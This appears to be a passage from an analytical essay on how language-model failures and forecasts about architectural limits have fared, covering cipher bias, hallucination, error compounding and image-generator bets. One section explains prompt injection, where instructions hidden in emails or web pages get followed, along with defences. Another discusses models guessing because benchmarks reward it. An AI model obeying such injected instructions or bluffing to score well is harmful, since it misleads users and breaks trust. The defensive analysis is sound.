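|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a simple cipher | Right answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Right answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Version of the task | 42% | 23% |
| Encode a message in a simple cipher | Input | 21% | 11% |

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common on the internet than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. Given the same sentence in a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

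A rough calculation shows how a network can prefer a fluent but wrong sentence. If it decodes the letters only approximately, it weighs each candidate sentence by how well it fits the letters, multiplied by how common it is as text. Suppose the right sentence fits the letters 1,000 times better, but the wrong one is 10,000 times as common. The network then prefers the wrong sentence by 10 to 1. If it decodes every letter reliably, the fit to the letters outweighs any difference in how common the sentences are. Training a model to work step by step should therefore weaken its bias toward common sentences.

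*Embers of Autoregression* left instruction tuning for future work, on the conjecture that pre-training shapes a model more because it lasts much longer. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested part of that conjecture in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, using an early version of o1, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering.

o1 did much better than earlier models on rare versions of tasks. It scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when using the second letters. Scores so close to 100% could hardly have shown a gap between the common and rare versions, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list much more accurately in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also decoded a shift of 13 better than a shift of 12, except when the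 answers were highly probable sentences.

The probability of the answer still strongly affected accuracy. On the cipher task, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely, compared with 13% and 51% for GPT-4. Reasoning had removed many errors, but the gap between the least and most likely answers grew from 38 points to 45. One reason may be that o1 still generates its reasoning by predicting text, so the same bias can affect each step.

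Better instructions can help too. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) used prompts that explain how to decode the cipher, including what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet. Accuracy generally rose most for the uncommon shifts, so some of the difficulty with rare tasks seems to come from finding or following the right procedure. McCoy and colleagues suggested letting models run code, which would make the probability of the decoded sentence irrelevant as long as the code was correct.

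By 2024, the effect of a task's rarity appeared in harder cases than before, and models made fewer errors on unlikely answers, though those errors followed the same pattern. Models have improved a great deal since o1, so its 47% is a poor guide to current performance. To find out whether the pattern survives, researchers would need to use tasks hard enough to produce errors, as McCoy and colleagues did with sorting.

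### Why models invent facts

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Their explanation of made-up answers like these, usually called hallucinations, has one part about pre-training and another about what happens afterwards. It doesn't depend on the model being a transformer, or even on next-word prediction.

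The part about pre-training compares producing true statements with recognising them. Any language model can serve as a classifier if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible false statements. Let *c* be the classifier's error rate on an equal mix of valid statements and random false ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that the share of the model's own output that is false is at least

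2*c* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ,

where |*V*| is the number of valid statements and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. Here, good calibration means that the model's output exceeds the probability threshold about as often as real text does. Pre-training pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could reduce its prediction error just by rescaling its probabilities.

For example, no pattern connects a person's name to their birthday, so a model that hasn't seen the birthday can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. The classifier will often fail, so a calibrated model will state some false birthdays. To estimate how many, the proof uses Alan Turing's idea that the share of things seen exactly once in a sample indicates how much remains unseen. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.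 The exact bound subtracts δ and some smaller terms, which come to about 2 percentage points with 100 million training examples but 12 with a million.

Proofs of this kind depend on what counts as a hallucination. *Innovation* (2026) examines an earlier version by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, in which a "fact" is any statement that the source of the training text could produce. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it said something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The 2025 proof divides statements into valid ones and errors, but it assumes that the training text contains no errors.

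None of this makes hallucination inevitable in a deployed model. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial exception, a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". It avoids errors by giving up calibration. Post-training can also make a model less calibrated, as happened with GPT-4, which was well calibrated before reinforcement learning but less so afterwards.

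Why, then, do post-trained models still guess? Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers try to do well on. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with any chance of being right beats "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers as simply right or wrong. They propose telling models that a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model that is right with probability *p* then gains from answering only if

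*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0,

which simplifies to *p* > *t*. With *t* = 0.9, for example, a wrong answer costs nine points and a model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

If this explanation is right, developers should be able to greatly reduce guessing without a new architecture. Recent scores suggest that some have. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that benchmarks models, introduced a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers. At first, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones to its difficult questions. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, which include those it answered partially or declined to answer.

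TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a rate of 91% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 38 points below Gemini 3 Pro's. In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed a rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so the older rates aren't strictly comparable with the new ones.

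The rate measures how readily a model guesses, not how often it is wrong overall. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% of the questions right, more than any other model, and had a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right. It would then be a model that guesses readily, but on fewer questions than the others because it gets more of them right.

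At the other extreme, the tiny model LFM3-1.7B had a rate of only 8%, so a model evidently doesn't need much knowledge or capacity to avoid guessing. But a low rate isn't always good, because a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero, and a cautious model may withhold answers it would have got right.

The wide range among leading models fits the view that guessing depends on what developers reward, but doesn't prove it, because the scores don't show what Google changed between generations. In terms of the four outcomes, the error has shrunk to very little in some models and persists in others. The theorem about base models is still valid, and is consistent with this improvement.

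### Instructions hidden in data

Many products give a language model both a developer's instructions and outside material, such as emails or web pages. In a prompt injection, the outside material also contains instructions, and the model follows them. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, a technical director there, argued that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely.

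His argument rests on a comparison with databases, which had a similar weakness. Attackers could enter text in a web form, and the database would execute it as a command in SQL, its query language. The remedy was to pass the command and the data separately, so that the database never executes the data. A language model has no such separation, because instructions and data arrive as one sequence of tokens, and the model uses all of it to predict the next token.

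Developers can try to detect injected instructions, mark which text is data, or train the model to prioritize the developer's instructions. David C accepts that such methods can reduce the risk, but says they add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't inherently make one. He recommends limiting the damage with ordinary software that restricts what the system can do. For example, a model reading a stranger's email should have no more access to tools than the stranger would.

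This argument rests partly on the claim that a model only ever predicts the next token. That doesn't establish a limit, just as describing a piano as hammers and strings, in Millière and Buckner's example, doesn't show that it can't produce harmony. Developers can mark where each piece of text came from, and a transformer can learn to treat text differently based on those marks.

The lack of any guarantee is a stronger premise. A database separates commands from data by design, but a model has to learn to do this, and learned behaviour can fail on inputs unlike those in training. Complete separation would also defeat the purpose of many products. To summarise a document, a model must let the content affect its output while ignoring any commands in it. The content and the commands are in the same text, and sometimes the user wants the model to act on a request in an email.

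David C's post gives no success rates for attacks, so it doesn't show how much training has reduced them. But even a large reduction might not be enough. If training cut the success rate of a single attempt from 50% to 1%, an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts would still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. For most other errors in this section, a 1% rate would count as solving the problem.

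Training can therefore make the error rarer, but there is still no guarantee that the model won't make it. The safeguards that David C recommends don't provide that guarantee either, because they change the system around the model to limit what a confused model can do.

### Did the limits based on architecture last longer?

Of the five explanations, two concern the input format, which is part of the architecture in a broad sense, and three concern training. None depends on the number of layers or on how attention works.

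| Failure | Basis of the explanation | What reduces it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing facts | Training objective and data | Training text in both orders | Disappears with such training; probably remains for obscure facts |
| Counting letters | Input format | Spelling out the word | Disappears for short words when the model reasons |
| Unlikely answers | Training objective and data | Reasoning, clear procedures, running code | Shrinks and moves to harder cases |
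| Invented facts | Training objective, then scoring | Rewarding "I don't know" | Shrinks greatly in some models, persists in others |
| Hidden instructions | Input format | Training, marking data, restricting access | Persists as a security risk |

Whether a failure was blamed on architecture or training doesn't predict whether it lasted. The input format causes both miscounting letters, the most thoroughly repaired failure, and following hidden instructions, the one least likely to be completely repaired. Failures blamed on training also had mixed outcomes. There is no sign of a strong relationship, but with only five well-known cases, a weak one could easily go unnoticed.

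Whether the model can recover the information it lacks seems to matter more. The tokens of "strawberry" determine its letters, so a model can learn the spelling and write it out. A birthday that never appeared in training can't be inferred from other facts, so the model has to look it up or decline to answer.

The standard of success also matters, because a letter counter can be reliable despite occasional mistakes, while protection against attackers has to hold for whatever inputs they choose. David C's argument makes a guarantee of such protection look unlikely, but it doesn't prove that no weights could provide one. By contrast, the limit on how many result lists a single-vector search system can produce is proven to hold for any weights.

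The explanations based on training were also more modest, which is partly why they have held up. *Embers of Autoregression* predicted a tendency, not an inability, and o1 still showed that tendency while making far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues said what would have to change for models to guess less, so a rate of 4% is compatible with their account, though it would refute the claim that the architecture makes language models always bluff.

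## How accurate have forecasts based on architecture been?

Several researchers and writers have publicly predicted that language models would never do certain things, or would not do them without a new design. Forecasts that models could not do a particular task have mostly failed, in one case within the year. Forecasts that a broad weakness would persist have been more accurate but are harder to check. People who expected progress to remove a failure quickly have also often been wrong about the timing.

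### Errors that accumulate word by word

The best-known forecast came from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. It concerned autoregressive models, which generate each token from the text so far, as the GPT models do. In a talk in March 2023, LeCun called such models "doomed" because each new token might take the answer outside the set of correct answers. PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar* quotes his slides. If that happens with probability *e* at each token, the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct, "assuming independence of errors", is

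(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

In a thread reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun added that training can make *e* smaller but "one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely". He thought a solution would require non-autoregressive language models.

The formula assumes that *e* is the same at every step, whatever came before, and that the model cannot correct an error. If a model corrects a share *r* of its errors, *e* becomes *e*(1 − *r*). The table shows the effect when *e* is 0.01.

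| Steps | No errors repaired | 95% of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.61 |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 0.007 |

*Probability that the whole output is correct.*

Repairing a fixed share of errors delays the decline in success rate but does not prevent it. To keep that rate constant as outputs get longer, a model has to reduce its rate of unrepaired errors in proportion. It can sometimes do this by checking the finished work, for example by running a program's tests and trying again until they pass. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and asks whether its assumptions fit systems with such a check.

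LeCun's definition of *e* also makes it hard to measure. Suppose a model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney. No, it's Canberra." It has made a mistake, but its final answer is correct. So *e* has to be the rate of mistakes that the model never corrects, which could be far lower than the rate of all its mistakes.

*Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun called the assumption that errors are independent a strong one in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman.

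### Testing the formula on long tasks

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how errors accumulate on a task that needs no planning. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each five-letter word in it. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning, even the best one, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake by turn 15 in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per step, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that failure rate. LeCun's formula was too optimistic for these models because their error rate rose as they went on.

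To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers a model's history contained, the more mistakes it made at turn 100. Very large models performed well with a long history of correct answers, but wrong answers still made them worse. Asking models to check their work did not fully solve the problem.

When Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern in the text, or that it may have helped that the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns. Neither cause involves a change to the architecture, which was still autoregressive.

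The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six without a chain of thought, while DeepSeek-R1, built from the same base model, managed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it would make about one error in 10,000 steps and complete 20,000 steps without error only about 13% of the time. The formula therefore still sets a limit, but at thousands of steps.

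Architecture may still affect where the limit is. Qwen3-Next, which uses standard attention in only some of its layers, did better than larger models that use it in every layer. The task is also much simpler than real work, since a wrong sum cannot cause anything else to fail.

METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, uses more realistic software tasks and times human experts on them. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a task takes humans when the model is expected to succeed at it half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better "ability to adapt to mistakes", which LeCun's formula leaves out.

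GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In May 2026, METR added a warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues said in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

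METR's results also bear on whether failures are independent. METR runs each task six times. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, which took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, the model would succeed all six times on only one task in 64. Failure therefore depends much more on the particular task than on chance errors that accumulate during a run.

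Difficulty also does not rise steadily with task length. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Difficulty rose again beyond 30 minutes.

The most recent evidence comes from work inside OpenAI, which estimated how often its agents completed research tasks without help, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

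| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If a task twice as long had twice as many chances to go wrong, its success rate would be the square of the shorter task's rate. For the longer tasks, that would be about 5% in March and 21% in October, well below the actual 13% and 35%. But researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and may delegate a long one only when it looks suitable for an agent. The mix of tasks also changed between March and October, so better choices of what to delegate could explain some of the improvement.

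One could defend LeCun by arguing that these agents are no longer plain language models, since they run code, read error messages and try again. That is fair if his forecast was about a model that writes an answer once, with no feedback. But the defence doesn't extend to his claim that a solution would require giving up autoregressive generation, because DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 models are autoregressive even when they reason.

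### An object on a moving table

LeCun made a more specific forecast in an earlier interview with Fridman, in January 2022. If someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, the object moves with it. LeCun believed that no text explained this, because everyone finds it obvious, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it.

LeCun's premise was about data, so it would apply to any architecture. GPT-4 could answer such questions easily a little over a year later. It had been trained on images as well as text, and his example had appeared in text by then, so its success is imperfect evidence against the premise. But the premise was weak from the start, because a model doesn't need a sentence that states the rule if it can work it out from thousands of stories in which people carry trays, move furniture and spill drinks.

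LeCun's broader view was that text alone gives a poor understanding of the physical world. One easy question about a table can't settle that, even though he chose the question himself.

### Meaning and "any pure LM"

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued more generally in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning. By "form" they meant the observable side of language, such as written characters, and by "meaning" the relation between form and something outside language, especially what the speaker intends to communicate.

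They illustrated this with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands. It learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them. Then a bear attacks the other, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has never seen a stick or a bear, so it can't give useful advice.

Most of Bender and Koller's argument can't be checked by testing a model, because someone who accepts their definition of meaning can say that a correct answer merely imitates understanding. But their paper's appendix includes a forecast that can be checked. They had GPT-2 continue "Three plus five equals", saw it fail, and argued that the problem was beyond "any pure LM". GPT-3, which OpenAI published the same year, added two-digit numbers almost perfectly when the prompt contained a few examples. GPT-3 was a base model trained only to predict text,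 so the forecast was wrong.

Bender and Koller's paper already contains a better reply for later models. They allowed that a system might learn meaning if its training included something besides form, such as pictures or tests that show what a program does. Post-training often provides this kind of information, for instance by rewarding code that passes its tests. Their argument may therefore not apply to the deployed models of 2026, in which case it is no basis for predicting what those models will fail to do.

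Bender remains sceptical of claims about AI progress. In the 2026 article *主張：「超知能」近づく？*, Gebru and Bender argued that recent mathematical results were less novel than they appeared. This differs from the objection that a language model could not produce them. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI released formal versions of many of its proofs, which a computer can check whether or not the model understands meaning.

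### A bet about a fox wearing lipstick

The clearest forecast was a bet about image generators, because both sides agreed on the test in advance. In 2022, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 often drew all the things a prompt mentioned but combined them wrongly. If the prompt described an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Surge AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, said it acted like a "bag-of-words" model, which ignores word order.

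The blogger Scott Alexander expected such problems to disappear "with a few months of future research". A reader called Vitor replied that the problems came from the lack of an internal model of the world. He wrote that truly solving them "seems AI-complete to me", meaning about as hard as building a machine with general human intelligence. They bet $100 on five prompts. Alexander would win if a generator could draw at least three of the scenes correctly by June 2025, with ten attempts at each.

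Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* records the results.

| Date | Best generator | Scenes drawn correctly | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Google Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, confirmed by the bet's judge |

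Allowing ten attempts per prompt made the test fairly easy, because a generator that drew a scene correctly only 7% of the time would still have about an even chance of passing. But GPT-4o got all five prompts right on the first try.

Alexander won, but his win is weaker evidence about architecture than it seems. OpenAI describes GPT-4o's image generator as autoregressive, whereas DALL-E 2 was a diffusion model that relied on CLIP's vectors, so someone who had blamed that specific design could still be right. The result is harder to reconcile with Vitor's premise, unless GPT-4o had the kind of world model he meant. The switch was also to autoregressive generation, which LeCun had called doomed.

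### Marcus's objections

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, accepted that Alexander had won. But in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he objected that the five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them or on similar examples. He argued that success on them therefore didn't show that GPT-4o had mastered compositionality, the ability to build the meaning of a whole from its parts.

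He gave GPT-4o a new prompt for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander had also found a prompt that was too hard for it, in which a fox with a raven on its shoulder held a basketball and read a newspaper.

Both new prompts asked for more details than the ones in the bet, so they don't show that GPT-4o had memorised the old ones. A fairer comparison would use new prompts of the same difficulty. Marcus reported one himself, for a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball balanced on it, and GPT-4o drew it correctly. The failures now seem to occur in more complicated scenes than before.

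Marcus then predicted that people would still easily find such counterexamples at the end of 2027, "because of limitations inherent in LLMs". That date has not yet arrived, and the evidence so far is mixed. In April 2026, Willison (2026) posted a picture by ChatGPT Images 2.0 of a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle. Marcus had used a horse riding an astronaut as one of his examples in 2022. But Gautam and colleagues found in November 2026 that generators still often draw things that the prompt excludes.

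If counterexamples are still easy to find in 2027, that would confirm only the first half of the forecast. To confirm the second half, Marcus would have to show that the failures come from the design of language models and not from gaps in the training data, such as a shortage of captions about five-legged dogs.

His older claims have a similar structure. In 2020, he said that GPT-2's failures at simple reasoning were a reason to "consider investing in different approaches". A commenter on Astral Codex Ten who appears to be Marcus later summarised his main claim of 2022 as "pure scaling of training data would not solve hallucinations and reasoning". Another commenter replied that current models handle all of the GPT-2 examples perfectly well.

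The claim that pure scaling isn't enough may well be right, since much of the later progress in reasoning came from reinforcement learning and from having models write out their steps. But that doesn't mean models need a different architecture, because post-training can also improve their reasoning. Both sides of the debate in 2022 tended to leave post-training out.

Marcus has also argued that recent systems support his view because they run code, which combines neural networks with the symbolic methods he has long recommended. This is a reasonable point about systems that need such tools to succeed, but it doesn't explain improvements in models that reason only in text.

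### Forecasts that were too optimistic

Alexander expected the problem to be solved within a few months, but it took about three years. He declared victory in September 2022 in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, but withdrew the claim after Surge AI's evaluators disagreed. In Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), 85 forecasters gave a 90% chance of a win by the end of 2023, which did not happen.

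When that deadline passed, Surge AI's founder Edwin Chen explained the verdict in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*. He reported that the generators still failed to draw bells on tails and foxes in lipstick, although nine out of ten pictures of a cat in a top hat were correct. He was confident that a generator would win by 2025, and he was right.

Models have been slower to overcome their problems with negation. When the largest PaLM model's accuracy on negated questions began to recover in 2022, an optimist might have expected scale to end these problems soon. Four years later, Yoon and colleagues found that models still gave the same answer to many questions after the questions were negated.

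Forecasts that extend a trend have erred in both directions. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from about 5, and she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, ranging from 5 to 66 hours.

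In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues the opposite, that forecasts have overestimated what agents can do. He calculates that, for tasks agents complete 80% of the time, extrapolations from METR's benchmark give task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figures and 41 times as long as Google's. For *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid progress, the ratios are 111 and 114. Part of the gap comes from comparing different kinds of work. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real jobs and that agents do worse on messy ones. But anyone who used the benchmark to predict what agents would do inside a company would still have been far too optimistic.

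### Which forecasts people remember

We can't estimate a success rate from this small set of forecasts, because people remember some kinds of forecast much better than others. They retell a forecast that even "GPT-5000" will never learn something once GPT-4 has learned it, but they rarely retell a forecast that next year's model will still make arithmetic mistakes, even if it comes true.

Suppose critics make 100 forecasts and half are right. If people retell 40% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones, they will retell 20 wrong forecasts and 5 right ones. The critics will seem to be wrong 80% of the time.

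Selection also favours the critics. Marcus found half a dozen failures in less than an hour, but someone who looks for failures and stops on finding them learns little about how often a model fails. Vague forecasts create another bias, because nobody can score them. Forecasts that name a task are the most likely to be proved wrong, but they are also the most useful.

A fairer record would follow every item on a list fixed in advance. The eleven winning tasks of the Inverse Scaling Prize come close to such a list, and within months PaLM's largest version had begun to recover on six of them. But the organisers had chosen those tasks because models did unusually badly on them, so some improvement was likely even by chance.

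### The right weakness for the wrong length of time

Many of the forecasters had identified real problems. DALL-E 2 mixed up who was wearing the lipstick, GPT-2 couldn't add, and long outputs give a model more chances to fail. Kassner and Schütze were right that negation would remain difficult, although the improvements since then haven't required the architectural innovations they called for. Hallucination and prompt injection have also persisted.

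Forecasters went wrong when they assumed that a model's architecture fixed the size of its weaknesses. LeCun's formula shows how wrong a forecast based on that assumption can be. When *e*, the chance of error at each step, is small, a model has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 0.69/*e* steps, so halving *e* doubles the length of task it can complete at that success rate. Sinha and colleagues point out that although the formula seems to show that long tasks are hopeless, it also implies that small gains in accuracy can make much longer tasks possible.

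If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it grows about 35-fold in three years. Someone who measured *e* accurately in 2023 and assumed it would stay constant would have been wrong by roughly that factor in 2026, even with correct algebra.
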